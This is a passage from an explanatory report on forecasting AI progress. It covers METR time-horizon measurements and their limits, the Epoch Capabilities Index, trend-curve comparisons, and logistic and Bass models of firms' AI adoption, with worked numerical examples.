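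A few tasks could also change a result near the limit. METR has published about 15% of the suite, and when it left those tasks out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four machine-learning research problems caused almost all of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and METR treats the high scores as legitimate. In another check, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve dropped more steeply without the failures on easy tasks.

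METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its list with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The result was effectively a lower bound of 16 hours.

A forecaster who records "at least 16" hours as 16 treats the limit of the test as the model's actual time horizon. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 131 days, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to 16.6 hours in that time, so recording 16 puts the new model almost exactly on trend. The estimate from Anthropic's own test results was 87 hours. If later models were also recorded as 16, progress would seem to have stopped. Statisticians call such values censored and fit trends using methods that treat the true value as unknown but above the limit.

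Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the test lacks headroom only at a 50% success rate and still has plenty at 80% or 95%. That is true and makes the 80% horizon useful, but it can't simply replace the 50% horizon. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. For a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

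The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar limit in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it cut this to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Over a year, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, with success rates near 100% on the longest tasks. AISI had capped how much text a model could process on each task, and without the cap, success rates would have been too high to estimate a time horizon reliably.

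In November 2026 METR extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

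Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but few people will spend weeks on one so that METR can time them. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates. The open-ended tasks are hard to score because software cannot check whether an evaluation is useful or a research direction is promising. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but it remains uncertain how far gains on automatically checked tasks carry over to work that depends on judgment. METR had earlier found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

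### Keeping the old numbers

Economists learned to save old data because statistics offices revise GDP and employment figures for years. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built the best-known archive, the Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Each column is a vintage, meaning the whole series as a forecaster would have seen it on a given date, and the first vintage is from November 1965. Each row shows how the figure for one period was revised. Such an archive also lets researchers test forecasting methods fairly, using only the data available at the time.

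METR comes fairly close to this practice. It shows versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, publishes the data for both and keeps a dated list of changes. The list is less useful for recovering earlier figures. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR says only that it corrected a regularization mistake affecting its measurements, so a forecaster who wants Claude Opus 4.5's earlier figure of 320 minutes must look in the January announcement or an older copy of the data.

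Old figures also keep appearing in text after they have been revised. The question-and-answer section of METR's time horizon page, which went live after the move to version 1.1, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches version 1.0. The January table for version 1.1 gives the same model 214 minutes, or just over three and a half hours, and Lee's article of April 2026 gives it three hours. Someone who took GPT-5's figure from one page and a newer model's figure from another could mistake a revised estimate for progress between models.

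A statistics office can usually apply a new method to old GDP records, but METR can't re-run an AI model once its developer has withdrawn it, so some models will only have estimates from the old method. The withdrawal of models was one reason METR re-estimated only 14 of 33.

Scores on a composite index can change even if nobody changes the method. When an index such as the ECI estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models together, a new result can shift the score of a model released two years earlier. Forecasters who rely on such an index therefore need saved copies, which take little work to keep. Each copy should include the value and its interval, the version of the test or the wording of the question, and the download date.

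### Forecast questions that lose their answer

A change of definition can also make it impossible to say whether a forecast was right. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Several questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous abilities. For each of four categories, respondents estimated whether OpenAI would report a higher risk score by the end of 2025 than it had for its o1-preview model. The categories were cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

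In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework. It stopped tracking persuasion, which it handled through other policies, and narrowed the CBRN category to biological and chemical capabilities. Binksmith and colleagues therefore had to mark the persuasion and CBRN questions "ambiguous". The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved "yes", since OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini had reached the required level under the old rules.

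This leaves a biased sample. A question could resolve "yes" at any time during the year but "no" only on 31 December, so any question already resolved when OpenAI changed the framework in April had to have resolved "yes". Scoring only those questions would favor people who expected fast progress, whether or not they were right about persuasion and CBRN. A "yes" on CBRN had been a real possibility. When OpenAI released Deep Research, it wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, which would have crossed its high-risk threshold.

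Question writers can guard against some of this by specifying in advance which tasks count. For Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, the survey's organizers said that only the tasks in the original August 2024 paper would count, even if the benchmark changed. For RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, they specified the original seven tasks. But specifying the tasks doesn't ensure that anyone will keep measuring all of them. METR's published result for o4-mini covered only five of the seven, so the organizers could give only an approximate score.

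Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon has a milder form of the same problem. Fifteen days after Cotra made it, METR replaced version 1.0 of its tests with version 1.1. METR later called version 1.1's measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it extended its tests again in November 2026. Anyone scoring the forecast must first decide which version counts. A question written in January could have settled this by specifying the version and how to score the forecast if METR replaced it.

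## Projecting capability from past trends

A forecaster can't just add last year's rise to this year's benchmark score, because scores can't exceed 100%. Many benchmarks are also too new to have much of a record. Forecasters usually get around both problems by projecting a general measure of ability, which has a longer history, and then converting it into a score on the benchmark in question.

### From release date to benchmark score

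Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting what the best models will score. Their two most accurate methods work in two steps. A straight line first links the release date t of frontier models to a general capability score z:

z = a + bt.

An S-curve then links that score to y, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model gets right:

y = σ(cz + d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

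The forecaster finds a, b, c and d by fitting the equations to past models. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If z rises by the same amount every year, the odds of success multiply by a constant factor. If that factor is four, a frontier score of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) rises to 50% after one year, 80% after two and 94% after three. The third year adds only 14 points, compared with 30 in each of the first two, even though ability grew at a constant pace.

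Putting the first equation into the second gives

y = σ(bct + ac + d),

which is an S-curve in the release date alone. A forecaster could fit that curve directly to dates and scores, and this is the one-step method. The intermediate score therefore adds no new shape, and any gain in accuracy has to come from the data. Only a handful of frontier models may have results on a new benchmark. The two-step method fits its S-curve to every model with a result, including weak ones, on the assumption that equally able models get about the same score. The line from date to ability can also use frontier models that nobody has run on the new benchmark.

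Pimpale and colleagues tried two general scores. One is the first principal component, a weighted sum of a model's results on several benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Earlier research had found that it accounts for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. Elo has no upper limit, but it only measures a model relative to the others in the pool, so a forecast of next year's rating describes how strong a model would be against today's models.

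The release date is a useful input because it stands in for two things that improve models and have grown fairly steadily, the compute developers use for training and the efficiency of their algorithms. Training compute seems the more natural input, but developers no longer disclose it for most frontier models, whereas anyone can look up a release date. Using the date also removes a step from forecasting, since to predict scores for January 2027 from compute, a forecaster must first predict how much compute developers will be using by then.

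For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and sorted them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and used it to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, where 0.082 means 8.2 percentage points.

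| General score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Few of the 38 models were on the frontier, so the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance. Both improve by a larger margin on the 0.125 obtained from the date alone, but that comparison uses the same small sample.

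Release date was the worst predictor in another test, which covered all the models and not just the best ones. When used directly to predict benchmark scores, it had an error of 0.146, against 0.102 for compute and 0.080 for Elo. Developers keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a recent release date is weak evidence of an ordinary model's capability. The method is for forecasting the frontier and would be a poor guide to what a particular new model can do.

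### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on three benchmarks in which models work as agents, using tools over many steps: SWE-bench Verified (fixing real bugs in open-source software), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research problems). Elo had come second in the backtest, but they used it as the general score because almost every public frontier model had an Elo rating.

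Scores on such benchmarks depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues gave each model a simple setup with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way, while the best public setup known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, a low-elicitation one from their own runs and a high-elicitation one that also used public leaderboard results. Binksmith and colleagues, who had surveyed people about the same benchmarks, recorded the results at the end of 2025.

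| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Best result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

A RE-Bench score of 1 means matching the benchmark's reference solutions, and Pimpale and colleagues put the highest achievable score at 1.67.

The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high, which is within the usual error of the backtest. The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast was too low by 0.40, or 24% of the assumed maximum. The root mean square of the three misses is about 17 points, nearly twice the 9.5 from the backtest. Three forecasts are too few to measure accuracy, but they suggest that forecasts miss by more on newer agent tasks than on old question-and-answer benchmarks.

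Elicitation probably explains part of the Cybench miss. Few people had tried hard to improve models' Cybench scores by early 2025, so the "high-elicitation" forecast reflected little of that work and was only 11 points above the low one. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only METR's scores for eight models and could not make a high-elicitation forecast. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 also leaves out two of the seven tasks, and including them could have raised or lowered it.

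The method also didn't account for the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this omission might make the forecasts too low, and it may have done so on two of the three benchmarks. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, perhaps because the method's S-curve levels off at 100%. If some tasks are faulty and no model can pass them, actual scores will level off below that.

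### One scale for many benchmarks

Elo needs a steady supply of human votes, and the principal component needs the same benchmarks for every model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has neither requirement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b is large if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

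An invented example with three models and two benchmarks shows how the formula compares models that were never tested on the same benchmark. In this example, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newer | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

The older model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 0. The middle model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which is σ(2), so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit higher, at 3. The newer model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which is σ(1), so its capability is 4. By the same formula, the newer model should score about 98% on the easy benchmark, and the older one about 5% on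 the hard benchmark.

The estimates in this example depend heavily on the middle model. If it had scored 38% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, that benchmark's difficulty would be about 2.5 and the newer model's capability about 3.5, even though the newer model's own scores hadn't changed. Real data have many more links, so one result matters much less. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

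The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ECI uses the same method but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make the numbers easier to read.

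Because the formula contains no dates, nothing in it forces capability to rise steadily. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found a roughly straight line for frontier models, with a slope of 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found that capability tracks METR's time horizon quite closely:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

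This gives about 180 minutes for GPT-5, between METR's original estimate of 138 and its revised estimate of 214. At 0.55 units a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

A single capability index doesn't show how models' strengths differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. An accurate forecast of the index can therefore still produce a poor forecast for a particular benchmark. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is especially hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates it. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect models to solve the benchmarks later than they probably will.

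### Which curve to continue

A straight line is only one of the shapes that could fit past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight shapes on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

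| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Jumps to a new level and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a bend | May change once, at a date found from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
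| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable constants nearly always fits past data better, but a better fit is weak evidence of better prediction. Epoch AI therefore used an expanding-window test. For the ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to the models released by June 2024, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and calculated the root mean square error. It then added one model at a time to the window and repeated the process until the data ran out. It had chosen six months as the main forecast horizon in advance, and also checked horizons from the next model up to a year. To test the ranking, it dropped single models or short stretches of data and checked whether a different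 curve came first.

Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, after which their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. A single straight line from 2023 onward did clearly worse. But several upward-bending curves did about as well as the split on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. This uncertainty matters more for longer forecasts, because curves that are nearly identical over the next six months can be far apart after three years. The test also benefited from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have fitted a trend to reasoning models that had not yet come out.

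Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models on this benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. The lack of acceleration could mean that the acceleration is confined to the kinds of task developers work on most. It may also tell us very little, because the index has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to show a change of pace reliably.

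The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error against an automatic score. According to Newsroom America, the technique is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Agreement among the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ECI and the mathematics index share benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and developers try to do well on all of them.

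Past scores alone don't show whether growth follows a straight line or a curve that bends upward, so the forecaster has to consider what is causing it. If AI is speeding up AI research, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, and an upward-bending curve makes sense. Infobae reports that METR estimated about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic came from the use of AI, though METR considered that number very uncertain. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. In that case, the pace depends on how long companies can keep increasing their budgets.

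The difference may not matter much for the next year. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

### The latest trends

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record on release, and another to 10 earlier non-reasoning record-holders. As noted earlier, the reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line 6. The reasoning line began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and it started nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning line. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

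Whether recent models are above trend depends on which line a forecaster uses. The non-reasoning line, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5, almost 19 points higher but almost exactly the 162.0 expected from the reasoning line. A forecaster still using the non-reasoning line would have predicted about 147 for January 2027, a level that OpenAI's o3 reached in April 2025.

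No model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 over the following twelve weeks. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in July. By 1 September the trend line had risen to 165, nearly 3 points above the best score. A similar gap opened a year earlier, so this one may not mean that progress has slowed. Between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and mid-November, the record rose by only 0.3 points and fell almost 4 points behind the line. Gemini 3 Pro then closed most of the gap in a day. Because frontier scores rise in steps, they will often be below a smooth trend line when a forecaster checks them.

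The reasoning line gives 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval applies to the next record-setting model only if a developer releases it around that date. It also depends on the line staying straight, so it leaves out the uncertainty over which curve to use.

METR estimated in January 2026 that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that trend implies a little over 9 hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, while the original seven-month doubling time implies about 6.5 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026, was 12 hours. This is above both projections, but the confidence interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours, includes them. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is extremely noisy. Such a noisy estimate for one model can't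 show that the trend has become steeper, and the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was beyond the range that METR could measure reliably.

The ECI offers a rough check on METR's doubling time of 131 days. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days. The rule comes from models that have both scores, so some agreement is unavoidable.

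### What a time horizon measures

In METR's original statistical model, the chance p that an AI completes a task depends on t, the time the task takes a person:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The 50% horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, which is 2^(α/β). Using this equation means assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a given AI by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from four hours to eight. In the outside study that found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, Drew Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve that all the AI systems share. They estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

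They tested the new curve by fitting it to some families of related tasks and predicting results on the others. It beat a standard version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from GPT-4's era. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the critique affects the history of the trend more than the current estimates.

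Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so the steady growth isn't built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's general ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's trend line may therefore track progress well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

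Forecasts of the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, depend on how difficulty rises with task length. The longest tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty rises after that. If two-week tasks are about as hard for AI as two-day tasks, a small gain in ability would extend the horizon from two days to two weeks. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours than below it, the horizon could stall while ability kept improving as before. A forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks by a given date therefore relies on a relationship between length and difficulty that researchers have measured only for much shorter tasks.

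METR (2026) concedes much of this in a note on the measure's limitations. It reports that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often models completed it, although higher-paid jobs should generally take longer. METR also says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, so the suite probably leaves out work that will stay out of reach for longer.

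### Benchmarks and real work

The larger dispute is whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's result shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people timed for comparison are a small, biased sample. METR had itself described many of the differences between its tasks and real work. Software scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or limit resources. METR also rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness" found in real work. The average is 3.2 out of 16 and no task scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

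Some errors in the human times understate AI capability, and others overstate it. METR pays its human testers a bonus for speed and averages only their successful attempts, and both practices make tasks look shorter than they are. But the testers are usually skilled programmers who don't specialize in the task at hand, which makes tasks look longer. Naam estimates that an expert who already knows the field and the code can be up to ten times faster.

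In 2026 AI companies began to publish data on their own staff's use of AI, which allowed projected time horizons to be compared directly with results on real tasks. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons projected from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours. If the whole tenfold difference in expertise applied, the projections would still be about four and three times as long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply.

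OpenAI's *Research acceleration* emphasizes a different part of the same data. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation shows that these numbers can contain both fast and slow progress. It treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and draws a success curve like METR's through both points for each month.

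| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly moves, because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks and flattened the curve relating success to task length. The 80% values are uncertain because they lie far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data, though the one for October happens to match Naam's adjusted 16 minutes. Which horizon to forecast depends on how people will use the agents. A researcher who checks every result and throws away the failures can benefit from a 50% success rate, but a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs 80% or much more.

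The company data also have weaknesses. OpenAI estimates both the success rates and the human times. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and if they choose harder ones as the agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. An average over all these tasks could change just because staff began using agents for different work.

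The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure AI research ability in dollars. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget up to which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people do. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record that volunteers had already optimized heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR checked them, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but these figures depend on an estimate of human cost that is very uncertain.

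This result is some evidence against the idea that AI falls short only where software can't check the answer, because a training time is very easy to check. People in the speedrun had spent most of their effort on ideas that failed, and METR's timed tasks involve much less of this trial and error. A forecaster interested in research output would do better to start from measurements like the speedrun, or from company data, than to convert a benchmark trend into hours of work. Such records are still short, though. OpenAI's series begins in January 2026, and the company had changed its method by November.

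## Projecting adoption from growth curves and firms' stated plans

The best models often get close to a benchmark's known maximum score, but the share of firms using AI could level off far below 100%, and nobody knows where. Forecasters can project adoption by fitting a growth curve to past figures or by using surveys that ask firms whether they expect to be using AI soon.

### Two growth curves

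The usual choice for a spreading technology is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that forecasters use for benchmark scores, but with an adjustable ceiling. Torrecillas, Papazoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Methodology to project Digital Decade trajectories towards 2030*, use this form:

y(t) = M / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

Here y(t) is the share of firms using the technology at time t. M is the saturation point, the share that will eventually use it. The speed of diffusion is b, and a sets the timing, moving the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The same curve follows from an equation for growth:

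dy/dt = by(1 − y/M).

While adoption (y) is far below its ceiling (M), it grows by a nearly constant percentage each year. It gains the most percentage points per year when it reaches half of M, and then slows down. The curve is based on the idea that firms copy other firms, so growth depends on both how many users there are to copy and how many firms have yet to adopt.

The Bass model, published in 1969, adds firms that need no example to follow. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

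dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) explains that the coefficient of innovation, p, represents buyers who act on their own initiative, and the coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of earlier buyers. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4, the remaining firms adopt at a rate of 1% a year at the start. Once half have adopted, the rate for the rest is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 21% a year. Multiplying F by the ceiling M gives the share of all firms that have adopted. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes a logistic curve with speed q.

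Both curves can only rise, so neither allows for firms that give up. Both also treat M as fixed.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Early in the logistic curve, the term e^(−(a + bt)) is much larger than 1, so the formula is close to

y(t) ≈ Me^a × e^(bt).

Early data therefore give a fairly good estimate of the speed b, but they determine M and a only in combination. A high ceiling with a late start produces almost the same early numbers as a low ceiling with an early start.

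The table shows two logistic curves that both pass through 2% in year 0 and 8% in year 4. One levels off at 30% and the other at 80%.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 19.5% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 24.2% | 40.0% |
| 15 | 29.1% | 69.0% |

The two curves have similar speeds, 0.41 and 0.37, and stay within about 0.13 percentage points of each other for the first four years. Even BTOS, with some 20,000 responses per survey, has a standard error of about 0.15 points when adoption is 5%, so a single survey could not distinguish them. The difference becomes obvious only after the lower curve passes its halfway point of 15%, between years 6 and 7. From year 7 to year 8, the lower curve gains about 3 points, while the other gains 6.

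*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early sales of household solar panels and predicted the number of adopters in later quarters. The predictions missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a detailed model of households' decisions. According to the paper, the Bass model did badly because adoption had not yet formed an S-shape.

*An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted logistic and Bass curves at a much later stage of adoption. Growth had been slowing since early 2023, and by May 2024 there were 112,086 installations. The fitted ceiling was 118,600, only 6% higher. The estimate of p was indistinguishable from zero, so the two curves described the data equally well. The ceiling could be estimated from these data because adoption was already close to it, which left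 little growth to forecast.

### Fitting the curves to AI

Few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI spreads, as *Toward a new AI winter* (2026) points out. One of the most prominent forecasts comes from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission establishing Union-level projected trajectories for the digital targets* (2023). The Commission had only one figure for AI adoption, the 8% of firms using it in 2021. Because a single figure can't show how fast adoption is growing, the Commission used the speed it had estimated for big data analysis from only three surveys. It assumed a ceiling of 80% of firms, slightly above the EU's policy target of 75%. The resulting curve reached 20% in 2030.

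The actual share reached 20.0% in 2025, five years early. With the same speed and a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for 2030 would have been about 20.7%, so the ceiling explains little of the error. The borrowed speed was too low. AI use grew from 8% to 20% in four years instead of nine, more than twice as fast as projected. The Commission did call the projection a conservative lower bound that left out the effects of new policies and investment.

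The first check had suggested that the forecast was too high. The Commission's curve implies that about 10% of firms used AI in 2023, but the survey found 8.1%. After the Commission published an update in July 2024, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the Commission now expected under a fifth of firms to be using AI by 2030. Brussels Signal's *EU nearly 100 years behind on AI goals, EC report finds* (2024) reported that the EU would need nearly 100 years to reach its 75% target at the pace seen so far. The revision made the forecast less accurate just as adoption was accelerating. Most firms had probably already answered the 2024 survey, which would show a jump to 13.5%.

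A forecaster can fit a curve to AI adoption itself using the four survey figures up to 2025. Only one logistic curve passes through the figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its ceiling is 37%. The table compares it with a curve that passes through the 2023 and 2025 figures and has an 80% ceiling. The Commission's values for the years between 2021 and 2030 come from its formula.

| Year | Survey result | Commission's 2023 forecast | Ceiling of 37% | Ceiling of 80% |
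|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | 8% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 8.1% | 10% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2024 | 13.5% | 11% | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2027 | Not yet known | 15% | 31% | 40% |
| 2030 | Not yet known | 20% | 36% | 67% |

The two fitted curves differ by half a point in 2024 and by 31 points in 2030. The 37% ceiling is also very sensitive to small errors. A 2025 figure of 19% would lower the exact fit's ceiling to about 28%, and a figure of 21% would raise it to almost 60%. For the ministry that wants a figure for 2027, the range of 31% to 40% is wide but usable, and it includes the 33% that comes from repeating the latest yearly rise. For 2030, the fitted curves add little to the forecaster's own assumption about the ceiling.

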